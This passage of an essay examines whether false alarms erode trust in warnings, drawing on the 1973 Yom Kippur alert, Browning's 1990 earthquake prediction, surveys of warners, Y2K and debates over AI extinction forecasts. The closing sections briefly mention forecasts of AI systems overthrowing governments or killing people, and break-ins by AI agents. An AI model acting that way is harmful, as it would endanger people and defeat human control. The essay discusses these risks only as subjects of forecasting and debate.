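Other accounts of the October surprise give the spring alert a smaller role or none. Betts himself writes in another footnote that the failure was largely due to people disregarding signs of war because they contradicted finished intelligence reports that played down the danger. Analysts committed to a theory can dismiss such signs without any earlier false alarm. Even before Blue-White, Zeira doubted that Egypt would attack, so the quiet spring cannot have created his opinion, though it may have confirmed it.

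Some of the warnings also never reached the leaders. On October 5, the day before the war, military intelligence circulated a long list of Egyptian and Syrian preparations. Five of the six senior analysts responsible for the two countries thought war was certain or highly likely, but the political and military leaders who received the list did not know the analysts thought so. The leaders therefore could not have dismissed these analysts' warnings on account of earlier false alarms.

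Before the attack, on October 5, Elazar put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front line, according to *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (Even, 2019), which credits him with a clear approach to managing risk. But Israel relied on its reserves, and the government did not mobilise them in large numbers until the next morning. This fits the cost-loss rule, which predicts that leaders who think a threat is possible but unlikely will take the cheaper precaution and postpone the expensive one. The spring alert could have lowered the leaders' estimate of the threat, but Zeira's reports could also have done so.

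The Algemeiner's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020), an opinion article, argues that Israel's generals and politicians were as much to blame as its intelligence officers. In this view, they failed to see that President Sadat of Egypt wanted a war to upset Israel's whole idea of its security, and they did not prepare for that kind of war. A better warning of when the war would start would not have corrected this misunderstanding.

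These explanations do not rule out a cry-wolf effect. If Elazar had not been wrong in May, he might have argued harder for mobilising the reserves on October 5, and with more success. Historians could look for evidence in the records of that week's meetings, such as a minister citing the spring alert as a reason to wait. Without such evidence, the order of events only makes an effect plausible.

### Why a lower threshold may not help

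Betts argues that warning sooner and on less evidence, the obvious reform after a surprise attack, can be self-defeating. A more sensitive warning system reduces the risk of surprise but produces more false alarms, which make leaders less responsive to warnings. He is similarly doubtful about telling analysts to assume the worst case or appointing a devil's advocate. An adviser whose job is to disagree will often be wrong, and colleagues may learn to discount whatever the adviser argues.

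Intelligence professionals take the problem seriously. Grabo's *Warning Intelligence* includes "the Cry-Wolf Syndrome" in a chapter on the hazards of analysis. The first half of Betts's argument follows from signal detection theory. The second half assumes the cry-wolf effect, which researchers have had a lot of trouble finding in surveys about tornado warnings. Elazar's case supports that assumption, but only through Handel's account.

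Under the cost-loss rule, leaders may well be more prone to the effect than the public, because their precautions do more harm. A prime minister who mobilises the reserves takes much of the workforce out of the economy and may alarm a neighbour into attacking first. But leaders can question the analyst about the evidence, which someone who hears only a siren cannot do.

Betts is also pessimistic about reorganisation. Shlaim listed reforms proposed for Israel after the October war, including a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister and more independence for civilian intelligence. Betts matched each one to an office or arrangement the United States already had, yet American intelligence had also failed to predict the war. He attributes most major warning failures to leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates.

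## How experts are judged when the event they warned of does not happen

Elazar had to persuade colleagues who knew him and could read the same intelligence. But when an expert warns the public, most listeners know only the forecast and what happened next. Iben Browning, a business consultant with a doctorate in zoology, publicly forecast a 50% chance of a large earthquake near New Madrid, Missouri, around December 3, 1990.

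### Browning's earthquake

A major earthquake at New Madrid was believable because three of the most powerful earthquakes in American history struck there in 1811 and 1812. Browning thought an unusually strong tidal pull from the Moon and Sun would set off faults already under stress. Seismologists almost unanimously rejected this, and a U.S. Geological Survey report, *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake* (Spence, Herrmann and colleagues, 1993), gives their reasons. The pull expected that December was slightly weaker than a peak in 1964, when no significant earthquake occurred. The chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake in the region in any two-day period was about 1 in 60,000.

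Many people prepared anyway. Missouri homeowners paid nearly $22 million to add earthquake cover to their insurance, and school closures kept up to 40,000 of the state's students at home on December 3. People prepared partly because David Stewart, a geophysicist who directed an earthquake centre at Southeast Missouri State University, vouched for Browning's record, telling reporters that Browning "verifiably has hit several home runs". A panel of earth scientists advising the Geological Survey found no support for the claimed successes, but it had at first declined to evaluate the prediction and did not publish its findings until October 18.

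The earthquake did not come. Between November 25 and December 10, no earthquake as large as magnitude 6 occurred anywhere on Earth.

Erwin Atwood and Ann Marie Major surveyed the same panel of people about the prediction over time. *Annotated Bibliography for Public Risk Communication* (Mileti, Bandy and colleagues, 2006) summarises their 1998 paper. After the date had passed, 46.7% of the panel said they would pay less attention to a future earthquake prediction, and 16.7% said they would pay more. Atwood and Major concluded that a cancelled threat produces a false alarm effect, as it had in laboratory experiments. They also found that the news media had contributed substantially to the effect but were not blamed for it.

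This is a much clearer loss of credibility than researchers have found after tornado warnings, probably partly because it was obvious that the prediction had failed. Browning had named a day for the earthquake, and television crews had gone to New Madrid to wait for it. People who hear a tornado siren often never learn whether a tornado touched down.

But the survey measured what people said they would do, and paying less attention to the next earthquake *prediction* was a sensible response. Seismologists had been telling the public for months that nobody could predict the date of an earthquake. Someone who learned this from the episode would ignore another prediction like Browning's but might still take the seismologists' undated warnings seriously. We can't tell from the two percentages whether people drew this distinction or came to doubt everyone who talks about earthquakes.

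Major and Atwood (1997), in *Changes in media credibility when a predicted disaster doesn't happen*, found that some people rated news messages about the prediction as more believable over time, while others rated them as less believable or did not change their minds. Norman and colleagues (2012) studied a hoax message that spread a rumour of an imminent earthquake in Ghana, and found that many people who knew the message was false were still willing to believe future predictions.

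The effect on preparedness is harder still to interpret. The insurer State Farm received about 2,000 applications a day for earthquake cover in Missouri before December 3 and about 50 a day afterwards. People may have lost interest, but those who wanted cover also had good reason to buy it before the date. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas credits Browning with making the region more aware of earthquakes and better prepared for them. He could have damaged belief in predictions while also prompting more people to buy insurance and bottled water.

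Stewart suffered more than most. An opinion article in the Southeast Missourian said that his association with Browning had hurt him, his centre and the university, and suggested he would be remembered as "the scientist who called quake". Yet much of the damage came before the predicted date of the earthquake. On October 21, two newspapers revealed that in the 1970s he had backed a psychic's prediction of a magnitude 8 earthquake in North Carolina. Spence and colleagues say this discredited his support for Browning six weeks before anyone could know the outcome. His reputation therefore suffered partly because of his judgment about whom to believe, which is a fairer test of an expert than whether an earthquake happened on a particular day.

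### The fear of looking alarmist

Some experts may decide to keep quiet after seeing what happens to people like Stewart. Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) tested this in ten studies with 5,342 participants, reported in the working paper *Crying wolf: Warning about societal risks can be reputationally risky*. The researchers expected people to hold back most when a risk is unlikely but very large, because such a warning is usually worth giving even though the event usually does not happen.

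In the first study, 397 Americans imagined they were experts on biological risks who believed there was a 5% chance that an extremely dangerous virus would emerge within three years and kill millions. A $10 billion vaccine would prevent all the harm, but the money would be wasted if the virus never appeared. If we suppose the virus would kill two million people, the vaccine would save 100,000 lives on average, at $100,000 each, so the warning was easy to justify.

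Half of the participants would give any warning under their own names, and half would give it anonymously. The researchers told both groups that decision-makers would take the warning seriously. On a scale from 1 to 7, the likelihood of warning averaged 4.56 in the public group and 5.25 in the anonymous group. Concern about blame averaged 4.12 in the public group and 2.90 in the anonymous group. Fear of blame therefore made people less willing to warn, but the public group's average likelihood of warning was still above the middle of the scale.

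In the next study, another 539 Americans imagined a coming storm. For some, it had a 1% chance of happening and would kill 100 million people. For the rest, it had a 99% chance and would kill one million, so the expected number of deaths was about the same. Participants then said how willing they would be to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously instead of publicly. Willingness averaged 3.67 for the unlikely storm and 3.24 for the likely one, and people also feared more blame for warning of the unlikely one (4.39 against 3.65).

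In that comparison, the storm that could kill 100 million people is less likely than the other storm and also sounds less believable, so participants may have feared ridicule for the size of the claim as well as blame for being wrong. Researchers could separate the two by holding the number of deaths constant and varying only the probability, but the two warnings would then no longer be equally important.

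Caviola and colleagues repeated the study in Mandarin with 381 Chinese participants, who were more willing than the Americans to pay for anonymity whether or not the storm was likely. The researchers suggest that people in a more collectivist country care more about what others think of them. Participants might also have worried about how officials would treat someone who alarmed the public, a worry that depends little on whether the storm arrives.

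### Officials, researchers and judges

Members of the public have little experience issuing warnings, so the team also recruited people whose work might require it. In one study, 498 elected local officials in the United States imagined that they alone knew of a threat to their municipality's revenue. The team told them of either a 1% chance of losing $100 million or a 99% chance of losing $1 million, and asked whether they would rather publish a newspaper article about it anonymously or under their own names.

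The officials favoured anonymity more when the loss was unlikely. On a five-point scale, where higher scores evidently meant signing the article, they averaged 3.87 for the unlikely loss and 4.14 for the likely one. Both averages are well above the midpoint, so most officials apparently preferred to sign in either case. The effect was small, perhaps because politicians gain from being seen to act.

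Another study asked 500 AI researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences to imagine warning society and the government about two risks from advanced AI over the next five years, one unlikely but severe and the other likely but moderate. They were asked to treat both as equally important to prepare for. They worried more about being criticized for warning of the severe risk, with an average score of 3.56, compared with 2.96 for the moderate one. Such worry does not necessarily stop people from speaking out.

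There is some evidence that people are right to expect blame. A sample of judges and lawyers thought a decision to warn was less justifiable if the risk had not materialised than if it had. This is outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how things turned out instead of by what was known when it was made. Judges and lawyers might be expected to resist this bias, because their work often requires them to decide whether someone acted reasonably on the information available at the time.

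Warners can reduce the blame by stating a probability. When a risk did not materialise, participants found the warner more trustworthy and less blameworthy if the warner had said beforehand how likely it was. In LeClerc and Joslyn's salting experiment, adding a probability helped more than reducing false alarms. If a warner says only that a virus "could kill millions", listeners have to guess how likely that is, and some will later remember the warning as a definite prediction.

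People were also more willing to warn if there was objective evidence of the danger, such as an asteroid that anyone could see through a telescope, or if others had already warned. In a simulation, Caviola and colleagues showed how early warnings can start a cascade. Experts who think the risk is high, or who mind criticism less, speak first, and each warning makes it safer for more cautious colleagues to speak too.

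In such a cascade, the first warnings the public hears will tend to come from the most alarmed experts. Suppose ten experts estimate the risk of a disaster at between 1% and 40%. If the one who says 40% speaks first, listeners will overestimate how likely the group thinks the disaster is, and they will associate the warning with the expert whom a quiet period is most likely to discredit. Asking every expert for an estimate at regular intervals would avoid this. The researchers recommend doing so for a different reason, which is that people can't easily blame an expert for answering a question.

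Most of these studies asked people to imagine a situation, so they are better evidence of what deters people from speaking up than of how often experts stay silent. Participants in the first study could not lose a job or a friend. A real expert would have more to lose by being wrong but, if the virus came, would also have to live with having kept quiet.

### What a quiet year should change

Outcome bias is a mistake, but the outcome isn't irrelevant. It carries some information about whether the warner's estimate was right, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. Suppose one expert puts the risk of a certain disaster at 5% a year and another puts it at 0.1%. A year passes without the disaster. The first expert had given that result a 95% chance and the second a 99.9% chance, so the odds that the first is right, compared with the second, should be multiplied by

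0.95 ÷ 0.999 ≈ 0.95.

For a listener who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right, further quiet years would have the following effect:

| Quiet years | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the 5% estimate is the right one | Listener's own estimate of the yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 49% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.60 | 38% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 0.37 | 27% | 1.4% |
| 60 | 0.05 | 5% | 0.3% |

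The odds fall to 1 in 20 only after about 60 quiet years. After ten quiet years, the listener should trust the first expert somewhat less, but her estimate of the yearly risk falls only from 2.6% to 1.9%. By the cost-loss rule, she should give up only precautions whose yearly cost is between 1.9% and 2.6% of the loss they would prevent.

As with the swine flu advisers, a more confident forecast is easier to discredit. If the first expert had put the chance of disaster within a year at 90%, one quiet year would cut the odds that she was right tenfold, lowering the listener's confidence in her from 50% to 9%. People who treat both experts as having "cried wolf" are therefore making a large error about the one who said 5%, but are nearly right about the other.

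If the disaster does happen, the odds shift sharply in favor of the expert who said 5%. She gave it 50 times the probability her rival did, so a single disaster would outweigh about 78 quiet years. But some disasters would leave nobody alive to give her that credit. David Rode, who studied failed climate forecasts with Paul Fischbeck at Carnegie Mellon University, observes that "truly apocalyptic forecasts can only ever be observed in their failure", as quoted in *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021). We would expect to see a long list of such failures if the forecasters were wrong, but also, so far, if they were right about a small yearly risk.

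The table assumes a constant risk. If an expert says that a danger is growing and will reach 5% a year only in a decade, the next few years can provide little evidence against her forecast. If she also estimates the risk in those years, others can judge her on that estimate, so it is worth asking for one.

### Scoring many forecasts together

These calculations seem to imply that an alarmist might never be shown to be wrong. Someone who announces every January that there is a 5% chance of disaster that year could be overstating the risk by a factor of 50 and retire long before there was enough evidence to show it. After each year without a disaster, she could truthfully say that she had never called one likely.

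*The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a short story posted online, defends a boy who warns on three days that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers see no wolf on the first two days, stop coming, and are eaten on the third. The moral is that many false alarms should be expected before an unlikely catastrophe and are weak evidence that the danger is unreal. This is right, but the story vindicates the boy unusually early. If his 5% estimate were accurate, the chance of a wolf in the first three alarms would be only 14%, and the villagers would usually have to wait much longer to judge his warnings.

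A reader objected in the comments that people ignore car alarms because they are too sensitive, and that the villagers could reasonably ignore a boy who shouts at every 5% chance of a wolf. Whether they should ignore him depends on what they lose by running to the pasture. The villagers also have no way to tell an accurate 5% estimate from a number the boy made up, a problem the story leaves out.

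They could find out faster if the boy made more forecasts. Sixty separate 5% warnings that can all be checked this year provide as much evidence as one 5% warning repeated every year for 60 years. If he is accurate, about three of the 60 should come true, and the chance that none will is under 5%. An expert on pandemics can also give probabilities for next winter's flu season, the spread of a known virus to a new country or the result of a vaccine trial. Judging her by these forecasts would be far better than waiting for a pandemic that kills millions, although the evidence would be imperfect because someone can be good at ordinary forecasts and bad at extreme ones.

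The choice of scoring rule matters when events are rare. Suppose three of the 60 events happen. A common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between each forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. An expert who always said 5% would score 0.0475, and one who always said 0.1% would score 0.0499. These scores are close, even though the first expert's forecasts gave this set of results about 7,000 times the probability that the second's did. The logarithmic score, which is based on that ratio, shows the difference because it heavily penalises giving a very low probability to an event that then happens.

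Pooling also requires forecasts that don't all depend on the same assumption. Sixty forecasts of bank failures may all turn out wrong because one recession never came, and they then provide little more evidence than a single forecast would.

Browning's predictions are a good example because New Madrid was only one of them. The failure of a single 50% forecast should only halve the odds that the forecaster is right. But Browning also gave a probability above 50% for a magnitude 8.2 earthquake in Tokyo and slightly below 50% for one in California. According to a memo by Stewart, the chance that at least one of the three would happen was 87%, and Browning was "virtually 100% certain" of a major earthquake somewhere in a wide band of northern latitudes. The odds in his favour should have fallen nearly eightfold when none of the three happened, and to almost nothing when no major earthquake struck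 anywhere in the band.

Browning's case also shows why someone other than the forecaster should keep the record. Stewart was also judging forecasts together when he told reporters not to ignore Browning's "batting record", but Browning had supplied that record himself. Seismologists define an earthquake prediction as a statement of time, place, magnitude and probability. A forecaster who hasn't written down all four in advance can claim success after almost any earthquake.

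As one remedy, Caviola and colleagues propose that institutions let experts warn anonymously and publish the experts' estimates, arguments and evidence with a description of their expertise. Anonymity would remove much of the fear of blame, but without a record for each expert, listeners couldn't learn who tends to be right. An institution could give each expert a permanent pseudonym and publish the scores under that name, though in a small field colleagues might guess who the expert was.

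### The preparedness paradox and the Year 2000 problem

Even a perfectly accurate record of outcomes can mislead if people act on the warning and prevent the event, because the danger then looks as if it had never been real. This is called the preparedness paradox. It can't explain why the earthquake Browning predicted didn't happen, because buying insurance and closing schools does nothing to stop an earthquake. It applies much better to the Year 2000 problem, a fault in computer systems that stored years as two digits and could read 2000 as 1900.

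In the 1990s, programmers and other specialists warned that the Year 2000 computer bug could disrupt banking, power supplies and government services at the turn of the century. By most estimates, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and repairing faulty systems. Only scattered, mostly minor failures occurred on January 1, 2000, and many people decided the experts had exaggerated.

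The fault was real. Some systems failed before 2000 because they had to handle later dates. A grocer in Michigan, for example, sued the supplier of cash registers that crashed when customers paid with cards expiring in 2000. Other systems failed afterwards because nobody had repaired them. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave about 150 of them the wrong risk of having a child with Down's syndrome. Staff did not discover the error until May. Programmers could also set the clocks of test systems forward, see faults appear, and check that repairs had removed them. Nobody can get that kind of evidence about a terrorist who was deterred.

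The fault was real, but that doesn't mean every repair was justified. Critics pointed out that countries such as Italy and Russia had started late and spent much less than the United States or Britain, yet had few serious failures. Many small businesses that did little also had few problems. Defenders replied that some of these countries depended less on computers, and that everyone benefited when American software companies repaired products they sold around the world.

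As with terrorism alerts, a quiet outcome is weaker evidence against a warning where protection was better, so the places that did less are more informative. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a worried expert puts the chance of severe disruption without repairs at 80%, and a sceptic puts it at 5%. If repairs remove 95% of the risk, a quiet New Year multiplies the odds that the expert, rather than the sceptic, is right by 0.96, which barely changes them. If repairs remove only a quarter of the risk, the expert gives a quiet New Year a 40% chance and the sceptic gives it 96%, so a quiet New Year multiplies those odds by 0.42. Italy's experience should therefore lower our confidence in the most alarming forecasts more than America's does, unless Italian systems were safer to begin with or other countries' repairs had protected them.

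Whether to repair a program in advance also depended on the system. Fixing a payroll program in advance might cost $10,000, while fixing it after it failed might cost $15,000, including the trouble of paying people late. By the cost-loss rule, the company should repair it in advance only if the chance of failure is above two-thirds. For a program that controls a power station or calculates doses of medicine, a far smaller chance would be enough. The specialists could have been right about the fault and right to insist on repairs to critical systems, even if companies spent too much on systems they could safely have fixed after they broke.

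Experts can make such warnings easier to judge by stating what they expect both if people act and if nobody does. If an expert forecasts that a quarter of unrepaired payroll systems will fail in January, researchers can test the forecast even if most companies make repairs, by counting failures among the companies that did not. An expert who predicts only that the payroll system will collapse will be wrong if enough people believe the warning and make repairs.

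## What the evidence implies for AI risk experts

The specialists who warned about the Year 2000 problem could set a computer's clock forward and watch it fail. AI risk experts who warn of human extinction have no such test, so people judge them largely by their motives and by the warnings that have not come true yet. The argument over whether they are crying wolf intensified sharply in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. According to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, he wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of that at more than 10% within ten years.

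### The dispute over AI warnings

Some critics say that earlier warnings about AI have turned out to be wrong. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) lists alarms about lost jobs, unimaginable risks and loss of control, and writes that "none of that has come to pass". In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) argues that most predictions by people in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators.

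In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist Mueller (2026) puts warnings about AI at the end of a long line of failed alarms. In 1979, for example, the scholar Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving towards nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it. Mueller finds today's warners more careful. If humanity is still here in ten years, he expects those who gave a 10% chance of extinction to claim that they were "90 percent right".

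They would have no grounds for that claim, because a quiet decade slightly favours a sceptic who had put the risk at 1%, so the warner would lose a little credit. Mueller also agrees with a newspaper editorial that societies can restrain a dangerous innovation once they decide to. If fear of nuclear war encouraged that restraint, the alarm helped prevent one, and the peace that followed doesn't show that the danger was unreal.

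Other critics care more about who gains from the warnings. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI executives turned to talk of extinction in 2023 to draw politicians away from discrimination, deepfakes and other present harms. As late as 2021, European Commission documents did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the Commission's president repeated the executives' warning of extinction, and a few months later she pushed to weaken the EU's AI law. The timing fits his theory, but it also fits the simpler theory that ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made powerful AI much easier to imagine.

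Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* replies that the leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. Sam Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was debating the danger in 2013, when he did not work in technology. Researchers outside the companies worry too. In a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

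This is good evidence that many people who give these warnings are sincere, but it doesn't show whether they are right or who benefits. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that people at some companies believe what they say. He still thinks a decade of such talk has made the companies richer and more powerful, because investors respond to each alarm with more money. Investment also rose as the products improved, so its growth alone can't show that the warnings attracted it.

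Defenders of the AI risk experts also point out that critics seldom name a specific forecast of catastrophe that has failed. The best-known warnings support this point. The March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause gave no date for a disaster, and neither did the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that leading researchers and executives signed that May.

This defence is weaker than it sounds, because a warning without a date can never become a false alarm. The event always has more time to happen, so a forecaster who avoids dates will have a clean record whether or not she understands the danger.

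Newer warnings are easier to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collects several from November. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, with AI systems speeding up their own development in a feedback loop. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones calls that timing an outlier even among people who fear such risks, most of whom think they are more likely a few years away.

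Christiano set a clear deadline of six months, but he didn't say what probability he meant by "reasonable chance". If he meant 10%, six quiet months should lower the odds that he was right, relative to someone who saw almost no risk, by about a tenth. If he meant 50%, they should lower those odds by half. Listeners who later assume he meant 50% will therefore judge him much more harshly than those who assume he meant 10%.

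Katja Grace, who has surveyed AI researchers about these risks, objects to the defence for a different reason. On her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, she recalls people asking whether AI safety advocates had cried wolf about an earlier GPT model, and thinks she probably told them she knew of nobody who had. She now thinks that answer was a mistake, because it accepts that even one warning that did not come true would be shameful. Warnings about very bad events are worth giving even when the events are unlikely, so most of these warnings should not come true. Grace recognises that this argument could excuse an alarmist indefinitely, and she wants people to score warners on many predictions instead of denouncing them for one.

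Her argument shows when a warning is worth giving, but not whether it is worth obeying, because a warner and a listener can have different cost-loss ratios, as the shepherd boy's neighbours found. A researcher who calls for a pause in AI development loses little if the pause turns out to be unnecessary. Investors, employees and patients who might have benefited from a new medicine would lose much more. But a company that ignores the warning keeps the profits from its next model while sharing the danger with everyone else, so it can be too slow to respond even if it fully believes the warning.

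### GPT-2 and what counts as a false alarm

The GPT model that critics usually have in mind is GPT-2, which OpenAI announced on February 14, 2019. It could write several coherent paragraphs on a given subject. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the full model because of concerns about malicious uses. It instead released a version 8% of the size, according to MIT Technology Review.

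The company's researchers could "imagine" people using such models to write misleading news, impersonate others, fake social media posts and automate spam. They gave no probability, date or scale for these uses. They called the decision an experiment, said they were not sure it was right, and expected that other researchers could reproduce their results.

OpenAI released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, together with what it and its partners had learned. Whether the warning was a hit or a false alarm depends on which claim goes into the table of four outcomes:

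| Claim | Did OpenAI make it in February 2019? | Evidence by November 2019 | Entry in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| People could use the full model to produce convincing fake text | Yes | Readers found its text credible, and researchers made versions that wrote extremist propaganda | Hit |
| People will misuse GPT-2 within months | No | OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse | A false alarm, if anyone had claimed it |
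| Technology is making disinformation cheaper | Yes, without an amount or a date | Too vague to score | None |
| GPT-2 will cause a catastrophe | No | No catastrophe | None |

The evidence for the hit is fairly good. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, and that of a version about a quarter of its size at 6.07. The next largest version scored 6.72, and OpenAI cited the small difference between the two largest versions as a reason to release the full model.

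The evidence that misuse did not occur is weaker. The full model became public only on the day OpenAI reported its findings, so the findings on misuse covered only the smaller versions. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats. Withholding the model might have prevented some harm, but OpenAI noted that larger language models had come out since August, so a determined spammer may have had other options.

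People who remember that OpenAI thought GPT-2 "too dangerous" and that nothing happened have mistaken a warning that the model could cause harm for a prediction that it would. OpenAI made this mistake easier by not saying how likely harm was. American health officials had made a similar omission when they warned about swine flu.

Some people also distrusted OpenAI's motives before the outcome was known. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academic language researchers had reacted largely negatively. Some said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI could only be withholding it for publicity. A false alarm can't have caused that distrust, because nobody had yet had time to misuse the model.

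### What carries over from other hazards

Tornado warnings are so common that researchers can compare counties with different false alarm ratios. They can't make such a comparison for human extinction, because every extinction warning whose date has passed has been a false alarm, and anyone alive to check will always find this, whether or not the experts are right. The estimates of how much compliance falls for each point on the false alarm ratio therefore don't apply to extinction warnings. Bayes' rule still does, because it works for a single forecast. It implies that a quiet period should discredit a confident warner much more than a tentative one.

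Dated AI warnings are also easier for the public to check than tornado sirens. Residents often never learn whether a tornado touched down, but everyone will know whether someone has overthrown the government by May 2027. Browning's earthquake forecast was similarly easy to check, and after it failed, many people said they would pay less attention to the next one. The comparison is imperfect because AI researchers are divided, whereas nearly all seismologists disagreed with Browning. Still, his case suggests that a prominent warning that fails on a named date would damage trust far more than another quiet year after an undated warning.

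For some of the steps that might lead to a catastrophe, feedback depends on what AI companies disclose. On November 5, 2026, the research nonprofit METR reported that AI development at Anthropic had become very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. OpenAI then found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones. These reports bear directly on Kokotajlo's forecast for 2027, but outsiders can't fully check METR's report, which supports it most, just as they couldn't check the intelligence behind an orange alert.

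The cost of the precaution matters more for AI than for tornadoes. Lim and colleagues found no sign that false alarms stopped people from spending a short time in a safe room, which tells us little about whether governments would halt an industry. The cost-loss rule does carry over, with one addition. If a precaution removes only a share *e* of the risk, it is worthwhile when

*p* > *C* ÷ (*eL*).

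Suppose, to use invented figures, that pausing AI development would cost $8 trillion and extinction would cost $8,000 trillion, or $1 million for each of eight billion people. If the pause removed all the risk of extinction, it would be worthwhile whenever that risk was above 0.1%. If it removed only a tenth of the risk, it would be worthwhile only above 1%. In the second case, an official who accepts Hubinger's figure should support the pause, and one who puts the risk at 0.5% should oppose it. Both could support testing models before release, which costs far less.

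Officials decide on most of the precautions that AI risk experts want, but the evidence on how they respond to false alarms is thin. It includes a secondhand account of Elazar's lost credibility in 1973 and reports that police had stopped heeding the colour-coded terrorism alerts. Officials can question the person warning them, but outcome bias may still affect them, as it did the judges and lawyers in Caviola and colleagues' research.

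Officials may also fail to act for reasons unrelated to false alarms. According to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), President Trump stresses the importance of beating China in AI. He has chosen a voluntary arrangement in which intelligence agencies examine new models before release, rather than an industry-wide mandate. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks a few companies' control over AI is a bigger danger than an AI takeover. Someone who opposes strict rules for either reason may never have trusted the warnings, or may trust them but fear something else more. Inaction alone is therefore not evidence of a cry-wolf effect.

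Of the evidence on trust in warnings, the findings about warners' interests apply best to AI. The reaction to GPT-2 fits Rigos and colleagues' evacuation game, in which distrust comes from the warner's incentives rather than past alarms. Costly orders are more credible in that game, and resigning from an AI company can be costly. Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign away his right to criticise the company, and Coxon probably gave up millions, according to Astral Codex Ten. Such sacrifices are good evidence of sincerity, though a sincere person can still be wrong.

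Even an auditor that takes no money from AI companies can have ties to them. METR relies on Anthropic's cooperation for access, and one co-author of its November report received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. METR says its updated policy would require such a person to withdraw.

The laboratory experiments also differ from the AI debate in that each participant heard from one source, while the public hears many AI warners and may treat them as one. Jones, for instance, groups the extinction warnings with Bill Gates's 2004 promise to end spam within two years and Elon Musk's forecast of a crewed Mars landing. If 20 experts each issue a warning and correctly give it a 10% chance of coming true, about 18 of the warnings should fail. A listener who treats the experts as one source will remember about 18 false alarms from it.

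Grouping forecasts is reasonable when they rest on the same assumption. Mother Jones calls the people who fear extinction from AI a small world and notes that Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra of METR, who has given a similar warning. If several forecasters rely on the same argument about AI speeding up its own development, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If that argument fails, it should likewise count as one failure of a shared argument rather than several failures by AI risk experts in general.

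Some AI risk experts fear a lasting version of this grouping. *The Lemoine Effect*, an essay from If Anyone Builds It, is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer ridiculed for claiming that a chatbot was sentient. It describes a pattern in which the most easily alarmed person raises each concern too early, others correctly dismiss it, and society then struggles to take the concern seriously even after the technology improves. Caviola and colleagues' simulation, in which the most worried experts spoke first, lends some support to the early part of this pattern. The essay supports the later part with examples but no measurements.

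Events in 2026 count against the strongest form of the claim. Prospect points out that people had been voicing the same warnings as Coxon and Hubinger for years. Yet Hubinger's post had more than 37 million views when Marcus reproduced it. Earlier warnings had not stopped people from paying attention, although the view count doesn't show whether they trusted the warning or acted on it.

### Unlikely, prevented or unrecorded

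A predicted AI catastrophe may be missing from the record because it was always unlikely, because someone prevented it, or because nobody is left to record it. A listener should draw a different lesson in each case.

If the event was unlikely, its absence is weak evidence against the warner, and her other forecasts are a better guide to her judgment.

It is harder to tell whether precautions prevented harm. After January 1, 2000, people could compare countries that had repaired their computers with countries that had done less. A similar comparison is possible for ordinary AI harms, such as break-ins by AI agents at companies with strong and weak safeguards. It isn't possible for extinction, because one careless company could endanger everybody, leaving no unprotected world to compare with ours.

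When a company withholds a dangerous model, it also prevents the harm that would have shown the model was dangerous. The company can provide some evidence of the danger by publishing what the model did in controlled tests. Without such results, its claim to have prevented harm is no easier to verify than the White House's claim to have disrupted terrorist operations in 2002.

Humanity is more likely to survive a decade if the risk of extinction is low, so surviving one slightly favours those who thought extinction less likely. Some philosophers object that survivors could not have observed anything else and should therefore learn nothing from their survival. On either view, survival is at most weak evidence against a small risk.

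Forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to check than forecasts of extinction, because more people would survive to check them. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, notes that the usual way to hold forecasters to account, setting a deadline and waiting, works badly when the forecast is that everyone will die. He describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems forecast losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. The systems estimate that the chance of AI killing about a billion people is below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

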